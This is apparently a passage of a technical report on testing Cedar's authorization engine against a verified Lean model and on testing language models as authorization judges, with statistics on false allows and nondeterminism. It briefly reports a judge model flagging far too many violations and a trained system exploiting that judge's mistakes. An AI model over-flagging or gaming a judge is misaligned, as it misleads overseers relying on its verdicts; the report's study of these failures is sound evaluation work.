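The engineers found ten of the 21 bugs by comparing the production code with the model. They ran one other comparison test, which combined several policies without conditions to check whether the authorizers resolved permits and forbids in the same way, and it found no bugs. All six authorizer bugs involved the details of expressions, and four of them concerned internet addresses.

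A divergence doesn't always mean the Rust code is wrong. The paper attributes two of the ten divergences it lists to errors in the Rust code and one to an error in the Lean model, and describes the rest only as differences. The model wrongly rejected `::`, which stands for a run of zeros in an IPv6 address. Such an error in a reference evaluator can produce a false allow. If a forbid policy blocked an address written that way, the model would fail to parse the address, skip the policy and perhaps allow the request. None of the seven theorems covers address parsing, so their proofs would not have caught the error.

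Other divergences exposed questions that nobody had settled. The Rust code accepted octal numbers in IPv4 addresses and the model didn't. This can matter for security because some programs treat a leading zero as a sign of octal and read 010 as eight, while others read it as ten. An early, unreleased version of Cedar could report the length of a string, but the Rust code and the model gave different answers. Length can mean the number of bytes, of code points (the units in which computers store characters) or of visible symbols. A flag emoji, for example, is one visible symbol, two code points and eight bytes in UTF-8. The engineers removed the feature because they decided it would confuse more users than it helped.

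The three validation bugs date from before the soundness proof was complete. Testing a property takes much less effort than proving it, so the engineers sometimes test a conjecture first to avoid spending weeks trying to prove something false.

### The nine bugs that testing missed

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests failed to find, all since fixed:

| Bug | Why the tests missed it |
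|---|---|
| The Rust evaluator implemented `in`, the membership operator, incorrectly | No generated input triggered it |
| The Rust evaluator accepted text that wasn't a valid decimal number | The right input was too hard to generate |
| The validator never finished on some inputs | The right input was too hard to generate |
| The parser crashed on some malformed policies | The generators didn't systematically produce malformed policies |
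| The parser accepted some malformed policies | The generators didn't systematically produce malformed policies |
| The schema parser accepted unknown attributes | No test used malformed schemas |
| The function that links a policy to a template could crash | No test called it |
| Some valid policies failed to convert to JSON, a common data format | No test called the conversion |
| The validator checked policies made from templates incorrectly | No test called the relevant functions |

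The fault in `in` is the most worrying for authorization, since policies use this operator to check whether a person belongs to a group or a file to a folder. The Lean model and the comparison test were both in place, but they couldn't reveal the error without a suitable input. Membership can pass through several levels, so a good test has to build a chain of groups and check whether the group at one end belongs to the group at the other.

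Two kinds of test missed the parser bugs because neither produced policies that were almost right. Random bytes seldom resemble a policy, and a parser rejects most of them immediately. The other generators built policies as data structures and printed them, so the text was always correct. McKeeman's second level of test input, valid words and symbols in random order, covers some of this gap, and the Cedar team was looking into tests that corrupt valid policies slightly.

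The nine bugs are only those that somebody later noticed by other means, and nobody knows how many remain, so the detection rate can't be calculated as 21 out of 30.

### The process in 2026

In 2024, AWS ran each test for six hours a day, generating millions of inputs for most tests. The engineers chose six hours arbitrarily, but by the end of a run the tests were reaching little or no new code.

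The testing has since grown in scale. *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026) describes nightly runs of about 12 hours, each with fresh data. De Moura, Lean's chief architect and an AWS employee, puts the total at about 100 million comparisons a night. The model is fast enough for this volume. In the 2024 paper, its median time for an authorization decision was 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust code. De Moura gives 5 microseconds per test for the model and 7 for the Rust code. At his speeds, the evaluations for 100 million comparisons take only about 20 minutes of processor time.

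Käldström, a Cedar maintainer, reports that AWS releases no version unless the tests pass, and that a new feature remains experimental until it has a Lean model and tests of its own. The fuzzer's most useful inputs are saved permanently and rerun whenever somebody changes the code. These saved tests caught mistakes in early versions of new features before the nightly run could. According to Käldström, they also made it feasible to write another complete authorizer in Go.

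Keeping the model current takes work. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, reports that adding dates and durations, the feature behind the shop's 90-day limit, to the Lean formalization took 950 lines and 26 working days. Part of the work was resolving ambiguities in the written proposal that the developers might otherwise have discovered later as divergences. Adding tags for labelling entities took only a day. The same process now covers a policy analysis service, whose Rust production code is tested daily against a verified Lean version.

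### What "verified" means here

The word "verified" applies most directly to the Lean model. Lean has checked that the model has the properties stated in the theorems, and this check is only as reliable as Lean itself. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug that made Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and was patched in the next release candidate.

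De Moura recommends running several independently written proof checkers on the same proof and looking for disagreement, much as McKeeman did with compilers. Cedar's proofs are in a public test collection for such checkers, and Lean's *Test "cedar"* shows that several of them accept the proofs. A serious error in Cedar's theorems therefore seems less likely than a mistake in the definitions, which all the checkers take as given.

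The Rust code has no such proof. Pant (2026) explains in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that the tests compare it with the model only on a sample of inputs. Suppose the code and the model would disagree on a fraction *p* of the generator's inputs. If the tests are independent, the probability that *n* of them find no disagreement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*pn*). When *n* is 100 million and *p* is 3 in 100 million, this is about 5%. A night of 100 million tests with no disagreement is therefore good evidence that the two would disagree on fewer than about three in every 100 million generated inputs. The calculation is rough because a fuzzer bases new inputs on earlier ones, so its tests aren't independent.

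The estimate also applies only to the generator's own mix of inputs. Customers send a different mix, and an attacker will look for requests that the generator rarely or never produces. For the fault in `in`, *p* was zero or very close to zero, so clean runs were no evidence that the fault was absent. A clean run is evidence that the Rust code matches the Lean model on the kinds of input the generator produces. It doesn't cover software around the engine, such as the CedarJava library, where OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) records a serious vulnerability.

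Nor does it show that any customer's policy is right, which Cedar's documentation makes the responsibility of the people who write the policy.

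## Putting a language model in the place of the production code

A tester can test a language model that judges requests under a written policy by replacing Cedar's Rust code with the model and keeping the generator and the reference evaluator. Because the model reads and writes text, the test also needs one component to turn each request into a prompt and another to find a decision in the reply. Faults in either component can look like the model's mistakes.

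### The test harness

The program that runs such a test is called a harness. For each test, it:

1. generates policies, entities and a request, as Cedar's generators do
2. runs the reference evaluator on them and stores its decision
3. writes the same material into a prompt, using a fixed template
4. sends the prompt to the model and stores the whole reply
5. parses the reply into allow, deny or no usable answer
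6. compares the result with the reference decision.

There are six possible outcomes:

| | Model allows | Model denies | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference allows | correct allow | false deny | abstention |
| Reference denies | false allow | correct deny | abstention |

Abstentions include timeouts, refusals to answer and replies that contain both decisions. A deployed application should probably treat an abstention as a deny, but the harness needs to count it separately. Otherwise, a model that never gave a usable answer would be scored as correct on every request the reference denies. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether models used as guardrails respect permissions, reports unavailable decisions separately for a similar reason.

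*AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing framework for agents written in Java, recommends recording the versions of the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each word. Without that record, a tester can't tell whether a new divergence comes from a changed model or a changed prompt template.

The parser needs as much care as the prompt. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write database queries, and to reply "Access Denied" if the user lacked permission. Smaller models sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. A parser that searches for the phrase would count this as a deny, but an application that runs any query it finds would expose the data. It is safest to test with the deployed application's own parser.

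Asking the model for only one word makes its answer easy to parse but can make its decisions worse. When Klisura and colleagues removed the instruction to reason first, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1) of one GPT-4o-mini setup fell from 0.832 to 0.743. One of their prompts avoids this problem by letting the model reason freely and then requiring it to end with one of two fixed lines.

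Another option is to have a second model read the replies. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, used GPT-4.1 mini to classify free-form answers as grants or denials. This handles varied wording, but the measured error rate includes the second model's mistakes.

### A refund request in the harness

Suppose the generator produces a refund of exactly $500 on the last day of the 90-day limit. The harness might turn it into this prompt:

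```
Decide whether the policies below allow the request.
Deny it if it satisfies any forbid policy, or if it
satisfies no permit policy.

[text of policies 1 and 2]

Principal: Agent "support"
Action: refund
Resource: order 1003
  placedAt: 2026-03-02 10:00 UTC
  customer: Ana (fraudFlag: false)
Context:
  amountCents: 50000
  now: 2026-05-31 09:00 UTC
  sessionCustomer: Ana

Explain your reasoning, then end with one line:
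DECISION: ALLOW   or   DECISION: DENY
```

The reference evaluator allows the refund. The amount equals the limit, which `<=` permits, and the 90 days end at 10:00 on 31 May, an hour after the request. Ana is the customer in the session and has no fraud flag.

If the model reads the limit as "less than $500" and ends with a denial, the harness records a false deny. If the generator adds one cent to the amount, the reference denies the request, and an allow from the model is a false allow. A reply that suggests asking a manager and omits the closing line is an abstention. Because the model's answers can vary, a single reply isn't enough to show how it handles this request.

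### What a prompt can lose or add

The Rust code and the Lean model receive the same data, but the language model receives only a text rendering of it, and the same request can be rendered in many ways. If the template printed dates without times, requests at 09:00 and 11:00 on 31 May would produce identical prompts, even though the reference allows the first and denies the second.

If the template produces the same prompt for two test cases but the reference evaluator gives them different answers, no model can reliably answer both correctly from the prompt. The harness can search for such pairs without calling a model. A stricter check is to write a small program that parses each prompt back into a formal request and confirms that it matches the original.

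A template can also add information. "Ana wants a refund on her own order" reads more naturally than two fields that both contain Ana's name, but it states outright that one of the policy's conditions is met. The model no longer has to compare the two fields, so the test is easier than the real task.

Translating the policy into English is riskier still. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had models explain 587 AWS access policies in prose, then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone, and used a solver to compare the rebuilt policies with the originals. For reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, between 36.0% and 93.7% of the rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals, depending on the model. Some of the errors may have come from the rebuilding rather than the explanation. But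 when the models explained the rebuilt policies, the wording was very similar to that of the first explanations, with average similarity scores from 90.7% to 96.0% across models. Textual similarity is therefore a poor check on whether a translation has kept a policy's meaning.

For these reasons, a tester might start with a literal template like the one above, add more natural versions later, and record the results for each separately. If the model fails only on the English version, the translation is the first thing to inspect.

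Real prompts also contain text that a typed generator never produces, such as customers' emails, order notes and the results of earlier tool calls. A tester can add such text around a generated request, and the correct decision stays the same as long as the text doesn't change any fact the policy uses. An email claiming that a manager has approved a $900 refund is a useful addition because the refund policy has no exception for managers, so the reference still denies the request.

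Long inputs seem to cause trouble even without misleading text. Klisura and colleagues grouped database policies by length and measured how often GPT-4o-mini granted access that a deterministic policy engine denied. In one setup, the model decided and wrote the query in a single step. In the other, it wrote the query and a second call checked the query against the policy:

| Average policy length | False allows, one step | False allows, separate check |
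|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| 8,000 characters | 22.8% | 17.3% |
| 22,700 characters | 19.2% | 33.0% |

The separate check did better than the single step with short policies but worse with the longest ones. The table may understate how often forbidden queries got through, because Klisura and colleagues don't make clear whether its percentages are shares of forbidden queries or of all queries. If they are shares of all queries, the reported precision and recall imply that the separate check let through about 54% of forbidden queries under the longest policies.

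### Choosing inputs without code to cover

Code coverage guides Cedar's fuzzer, but it doesn't help with a language model, because the model performs much the same arithmetic on every prompt and its refund rules aren't written as code. The tester can instead cover the conditions in the policy. The generator can start from a refund that the reference allows and break one condition at a time, with an amount one cent too high, a date one minute too late, another customer's order or a fraud flag. The reference should deny each of these requests, and a model that overlooks the broken condition will produce a false allow.

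The reference can also help find difficult cases, as Gross and Spieker (2026) show in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*. They tested whether language models can explain decisions in small simulated environments, such as a slippery grid or a river-crossing puzzle. Their reference was a model checker, a program that analyses every reachable state of a formal model, and it computed the exact probability of reaching the goal from each state. A template turned states into questions, the language models replied in a fixed JSON format, and a program checked the answers against the exact results.

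To choose hard questions, Gross and Spieker used the model checker's own numbers. When a question asked which of two states was more promising, they scored its difficulty as

*δ* = 1 − |*V*(*s*₁) − *V*(*s*₂)|,

where *V* is the probability of reaching the goal. States with nearly equal probabilities are hard to tell apart, so they make better tests. The distance between a refund and the $500 limit could play the same role in an authorization test.

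Selecting the questions had a modest benefit. In 220 comparisons with randomly chosen questions, the selected questions produced lower scores in 75, higher in 61 and equal in 84. On the selected questions, Qwen3.5 scored 85%, Gemma 4 31B 70% and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B 43%, below the 51% from random answers. Gemma 3 1B scored 55% on randomly chosen questions, so a score on deliberately hard cases does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use. Gross and Spieker warn that rewording the template can also shift the scores.

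### Why overall accuracy misleads

In *LLMAC* (February 2026), Zisad and Hasan trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to apply seven rules for submitting, reviewing and grading homework. They reported 98.5% accuracy but no separate false-allow rate.

Their other figures make it possible to reconstruct one. All the overall accuracies in the paper are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test requests. The remaining scores then fit a test set with 29 requests to allow and 171 to deny, on which the model made three false denies and no false allows. This assumes that the published precision and recall are averages over the two decisions:

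precision = ½ (26/26 + 171/174) = 99.1%

recall = ½ (26/29 + 171/171) = 94.8%

The model had no false allows, but neither would a program that denied every request, and that program would be 85.5% accurate. The results for each action suggest that 26 of the 29 requests that should have been allowed were homework uploads, which the rules permit to anyone, and that the other three were requests to replace homework, all of which the model wrongly denied. If so, a program that allowed every upload and denied everything else would match the model's score of 98.5%, so the test can't show whether the model learned any of the harder conditions.

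The sample inputs in the paper raise a further doubt because they contain only a user, an action and a resource name. Several of the rules depend on how many reviews the homework has had or whether the student has submitted it, and the resource name at most hints at these facts.

The effect of a lopsided test set is easy to calculate. Let *π* be the share of test requests that the reference allows, *α* the false-allow rate among requests it denies, and *β* the false-deny rate among requests it allows. If there are no abstentions,

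accuracy = (1 − *π*)(1 − *α*) + *π*(1 − *β*).

A program that always denies has *α* = 0 and *β* = 1, so its accuracy is 1 − *π*. Under default deny, a randomly generated request usually satisfies no permit policy, so *π* is small and the program is very accurate even though it is useless.

Chernov (2026) had the same problem in *Brain API* and reported the two kinds of decision separately. Brain API is a proposed system for choosing how to carry out an agent's goal within an organisation's policies. The whole prototype is about 1,600 lines of Rust that evaluate rules Chernov encoded by hand. Its policy stage is not a language model answering freely, and building language models is an explicit non-goal of the design. The results are therefore not evidence about language models, but the method of obtaining labels would work for them too.

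Cedar's published example policies come with entities but no expected decisions. Chernov took an example about a streaming service, combined every principal with every action and resource, and ran the resulting 81 requests through Cedar's command-line tool. The tool runs the Rust production code, so a tester who wanted expected decisions from the proved model would have to use the Lean version. Chernov rejected Cedar's 7,600 integration tests, which do include decisions, because a fuzzer had generated the tests and their policies were too trivial or strange to represent real ones.

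The prototype agreed with Cedar on 78 of the 81 requests, or 96.3%, and wrongly allowed none. But Cedar denied 71 of the requests, so denying everything would have scored 87.7%. The prototype allowed seven of the ten requests that Cedar allowed. The other three depended on time limits that Chernov's rule format couldn't express. Chernov says the overall figure makes the prototype look better than it is.

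Preparing this test also exposed a serious flaw in the prototype's original design, which allowed any request that no rule prohibited, whereas Cedar denies requests by default. A language model could easily make the same mistake as the prototype, so the refund prompt states both Cedar's default and the rule that forbid overrides permit.

Higher accuracy can even accompany more false allows. Almheiri and colleagues report that a system based on Llama 3.1 8B was 78.0% accurate and granted 25.8% of the requests it should have denied. They also report a classifier that was 80.8% accurate but granted 39.3% of such requests. The classifier was more accurate because it denied far fewer legitimate requests. A shop worried about improper refunds might still prefer the less accurate system.

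A generator can avoid the imbalance by producing requests until it has equal numbers of allows and denies. Estimating the damage in use still requires the separate rates. If a shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and should deny 100 of them, a false-allow rate of 5% means about five improper refunds a day, whatever the overall accuracy.

### How well models have done

The published tests vary widely in what they ask of a model. One of the simplest is by Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, who gave a logic program and a language model the same structured facts about tool calls and required the same form of answer from both. The main results with programmatic or predefined labels are:

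| Source | Model | Test | Agreement | False-allow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almheiri and colleagues, July 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Requests from people in different organisational roles | 78.0% | 25.8% |
| Vatsa and colleagues, October 2025 | Several reasoning models | 587 AWS policies, 20 requests each | 59.1–67.9% | Not reported |
| Klisura and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-4o-mini with a separate check | Database queries, by policy length | F1 of 0.69–0.90 | 5.5–33.0% |
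| Zisad and Hasan, February 2026 | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | Seven homework rules, apparently 200 requests | 98.5% | Apparently 0% |
| Ravindran and Deochake, July 2026 | A reasoning model | 20 tool-use scenarios | 100% | 0% |

Vatsa and colleagues report the most discouraging result for a model that has to apply written policies. They tested each policy with ten requests that should be allowed and ten that should be denied, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, Grok 3, scored only 67.9%, although it rebuilt an equivalent policy from its own explanation 93.7% of the time. A model's ability to restate a policy is apparently weak evidence that it can apply the policy to a particular request.

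Ravindran and Deochake's perfect score is probably due partly to the structured facts, which the model did not have to extract from prose. But the score is based on only 20 scenarios, and a model that made mistakes on 10% of such scenarios would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* shows more clearly where models go wrong. In its tests, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and a guardrail model called Safeguard judged 1,215 requests. In one case, a model treated Bob as the owner of a folder because he owned a document in it. In another, Safeguard refused to let Diana see an expense she had submitted, because it missed a chain of permissions from submitter to editor to viewer. Such chains also matter for testing Cedar's `in` operator, so a generator for either kind of system should produce many of them.

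Requiring all three models to approve a request removed some false allows, but it also let any one of them block a legitimate request.

Models can also err towards being too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judged whether an agent had broken written rules, and two of the paper's authors labelled the same cases by hand. The model reported a violation in 77% of the 207 cases and the people in 20%. It wrongly reported 121 violations and missed four, so it agreed with the people about 40% of the time. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with them about 80% of the time, but would have missed every real violation.

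For one rule, the researchers also had a deterministic check. During training of the system that probed the agent, the violations reported by the model judge rose from 133 to 302, and the check confirmed none of them. The training had rewarded behaviour that triggered the judge's mistakes. This is a strong reason to use a program for the final comparison wherever possible.

Human review of the labels can also narrow what a test covers. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a reviewer checked each proposed label and discarded the case if the label failed the check. The results therefore apply only to cases that the automatic verifier could judge and the reviewer accepted. This probably excludes some of the most ambiguous cases.

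GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the models in the table with substantial false-allow rates, date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

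## What random variation does to the test

Even if a language model always gave the same answer to the same request, testing it on random requests would not show that all its decisions were right. As with Cedar's Rust code, a run with no errors would show only that errors are rare on the kinds of request the generator produces. If a fault affects one generated request in a billion, a hundred million tests will probably miss it.

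A tester who replaces the Rust code with a language model loses repeatability, which makes a single test result so useful. The tester does not lose a guarantee of correctness, because random testing never provided one.

### What repeatability adds

Suppose the Rust code correctly allows a refund of exactly $500. It will allow the same request every time as long as the code doesn't change, so one run is enough to test that input. If the code gets a request wrong, a developer can reproduce the failure and use a reducer to shrink the request. Correcting the faulty line usually fixes every request that depended on it without affecting the others. The developer then saves the request as a test, which will keep passing unless somebody reintroduces the fault.

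All of this is weaker for a language model. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a developer whose agent fails a test may not know whether the cause is a real defect, an unlucky sample or a change in the environment. They compare such tests to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code. Developers usually try to get rid of flaky tests, but here the variation comes from the system under test. A fix, such as a new sentence in the prompt or another round of training, can also change the answers to requests unrelated to the failure.

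### Why temperature zero does not make a model repeatable

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a support agent handling a refund dispute. It can look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At *T* = 1, it looks up the order 63.7% of the time and denies the request 1.9% of the time. At *T* = 2, the figures are 45.3% and 7.9%.

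At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score. Identical prompts still often produce different replies, because the scores can change slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends on the order in which they are added. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. If the two best tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can swap them, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token. In an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies changes in server load, and therefore in batch size, as the main reason that hosted models vary. Fixing the seed of the random number generator doesn't help, because this variation doesn't come from random numbers.

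The effect can be large. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 settings. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy was the same in all 12. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, but in another "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Reasoning models were affected most, probably because their replies are long, so an early change can alter more of the text that follows.

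In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small model make the same 32,640 next-token choices twice, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices (0.19%), all of them near-ties. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing, so batching was responsible. At that rate, if the changes were independent, a 300-token reply would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one. Most such changes would affect only the wording, but some could change the decision.

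A tester can also miss the problem. For one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed more than half of the choices at some sequence lengths but none at 512 tokens. Someone who tested only with 512-token prompts would conclude that the model was repeatable. Repeating a prompt on a server with little traffic could be just as misleading, because the batches might always be the same size.

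Operators who run their own models can remove this variation by using 32-bit arithmetic or routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that either method takes roughly twice the time or computing. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens with the fast arithmetic and checks them against a repeatable recomputation. Customers of a hosted model usually can't choose any of these options. With many reasoning models they can't even set the temperature, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

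Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. One set of 26 tasks involved customer service, including refunds. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs end the same way and 0 if they split evenly, and an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was modest for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some of the variation may have come from the simulated customers.

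Even if an agent always made the same decision on a given prompt, the test result would apply only to the exact prompt tested. Rabanser and colleagues also found that many models did worse on reworded instructions with the same meaning, and an ordinary customer can reword a request at any time.

### The chance of a wrong decision

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the system under test makes the wrong decision on input *x*, taking the reference evaluator's decision as correct. For the Rust code, *p*(*x*) is always 0 or 1. For a language model it can be anything in between. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing at least one error in *k* runs on the same input is

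1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the model errs on an input with probability *p* = 0.01, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model will always get that input right.

The average of *p*(*x*) over the generator's inputs is the overall error rate, *μ*. Two models with the same *μ* can behave very differently. One might always be wrong on 1% of requests, and the other might be wrong 1% of the time on every request. Running each request only once can't distinguish them.

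*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives some idea of how *p*(*x*) varies in practice. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with different seeds and temperatures, and another model classified every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one classification. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, though some of these differences were classification errors. The instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. In the detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests involving copyrighted material were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that answers vary when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. If authorization decisions behave similarly, *p*(*x*) will be close to 0 for most requests and much higher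 for a few, perhaps those near a limit or covered by awkwardly worded rules.

A tester who sees no errors can still calculate an upper bound on the error rate. The calculation is the same as for a night of Cedar tests. If the error rate is *μ*, the probability of *n* clean tests is (1 − *μ*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.0003, so the model might still make as many as 300 errors in a million decisions.

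A bound as low as Cedar's three in 100 million would be expensive to reach with a language model. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on short agent tasks for about $0.0009 per trial. At that price, 100 million trials would cost $90,000.

The 10,000 tests must also use 10,000 separately generated requests. If a tester runs 100 requests 100 times each and sees no errors, the model could still be wrong every time on about 3% of the generator's requests, because the tester tried only 100 different requests.

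### More requests or more repeats

Suppose a tester draws *m* requests from the generator, runs each one *k* times and averages the results to estimate *μ*. The variance of the estimate is

Var(*p*)/*m* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*mk*),

where Var and E are the variance and average over the generator's requests. The first term comes from the luck of which requests the generator produced. The second comes from the luck of which replies the model gave. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance. Repeating the same requests reduces only the second.

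If the tester can afford *B* = *mk* runs in total, the variance becomes

(*k* Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)])/*B*,

which is smallest when *k* = 1. The best way to estimate the average error rate is therefore to run each request once and spend the whole budget on new requests. At *k* = 1, the variance simplifies to *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*m*, as if every run were a toss of the same biased coin. This is why the rule of three works without any knowledge of how *p*(*x*) varies from one request to another.

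Repeats are still useful for finding unstable requests. Suppose a model is wrong half the time on 2% of requests and always right on the rest, so that *μ* is 1%. With a budget of 10,000 runs:

| Runs per request | Requests | Standard error of the estimate | Requests seen to get both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.10 percentage points | 0 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.12 percentage points | about 50 |
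| 10 | 1,000 | 0.23 percentage points | about 20 |

With a fixed total number of runs, running each request twice finds more unstable requests than running each one ten times, because it covers five times as many requests. Two or three runs per request always find the most, whatever the values of *p*(*x*). A practical compromise is to run every request once and then repeat only those on which the model disagreed with the reference. The repeats show whether each error is occasional or permanent, but this method misses unstable requests that the model happened to answer correctly the first time.

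*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Answering each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance and require the same number of answers as answering each question twice.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested this trade-off with real agents. They compared two ways for an agent to search for information before answering a question, using about 34 million tokens for each test design. A design with 446 questions and one final answer per search had a standard error 33% lower than one with 174 questions and five answers per search. More questions also required more searches, so they could not say which design was more efficient when they measured cost in dollars instead of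 tokens.

Their results also suggest that lowering the temperature does not replace adding more questions. Temperature zero reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison stayed almost the same because most of the uncertainty came from other sources.

Even when the aim is an average, one good reason to run a request several times is to vary the wording and see how much the result depends on the prompt. When a set of questions is too large for the budget, *Position* (2025) recommends asking fewer questions and keeping at least three wordings of each. It advises against asking for repeated answers to the same wording.

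### Voting

An operator can try to reduce the variation by asking the model five times and taking the majority answer. If the model is wrong on a request with probability *p* and the five answers are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

Voting makes the model return its usual answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. It lowers the error rate to about 0.9% for a request the model gets wrong 10% of the time, but raises it to about 99.1% for a request the model gets wrong 90% of the time.

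The effect of voting on the average number of errors depends on how many requests the model usually gets wrong and how many it only occasionally gets wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the model is wrong 10% of the time on 100 of them, 90% of the time on another ten, and never on the rest. It makes 19 errors on average without voting and about 11 with a majority vote of five, nearly all on the ten requests it usually gets wrong. Voting makes those errors easier to find and reproduce, because they then occur almost every time.

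For authorization, the operator might prefer a stricter rule that allows a request only if all five answers allow it. The table compares the two rules on a request that should be denied:

| Chance that one answer wrongly allows it | Majority of five wrongly allows it | All five wrongly allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 59.0% |

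The stricter rule, which requires all five answers to agree, also denies more legitimate requests. If the model wrongly denies a legitimate refund 10% of the time, the rule denies it 41% of the time. Even with this rule, the figure in the last row of the table is far too high for a security check.

Both rules also assume that the answers are independent. Bhardwaj warns that some providers store replies and return them again for identical prompts, so five answers may be copies of one. Answers at temperature zero are often identical too, so voting then takes five times as many calls and changes very little.

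### Reducing failures that come and go

Intermittent failures affect reduction first. Suppose a model wrongly allows a long request 30% of the time, and the reducer deletes a policy that had nothing to do with the error. If the reducer runs the shortened request only once, there is a 70% chance that the model answers correctly and the reducer restores the policy as if it were needed to reproduce the error.

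Running the request nine times after each deletion cuts the chance of missing the error to 0.7⁹, or about 4%. But if the reducer accepts any deletion after which at least one of nine runs fails, it also accepts 37% of deletions that lower the failure rate to 5%. After many steps, it may be left with a short request that hardly ever fails. A better rule is to accept a deletion only if the request then fails in, say, at least three of 20 runs. This accepts 96% of deletions that leave the failure rate at 30%, but only 8% of those that lower it to 5%.

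McKeeman's reductions often took more than 10,000 compilations. At 20 runs per step, a reduction that long would require more than 200,000 model replies. Authorization requests should need far fewer steps because they contain a limited number of policies, attributes and sentences. The reducer must also rerun the reference evaluator after each deletion, since the right answer may have changed, but that takes only microseconds.

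### Regression tests with three verdicts

Suppose a model gets a request wrong 30% of the time, and the tester changes the prompt to fix the error. One correct answer afterwards is almost no evidence that the fix worked. Nine in a row would be fairly convincing evidence of some improvement, but it takes 299 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than 1%. A regression test for a language model therefore needs a required success rate and enough runs to check it.

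AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's framework for such tests, runs an agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. It gives one of three verdicts:

- pass, if the whole interval is at or above the required rate
- fail, if the whole interval is below it
- inconclusive, if the required rate falls inside the interval.

Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The interval is roughly 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 90 successes in 100 runs, but after 180 in 200, the lower end is just above 85% and the agent passes. An ordinary pass-or-fail test would have required a verdict after the first 50 runs, when the evidence was too weak to support a pass or a fail.

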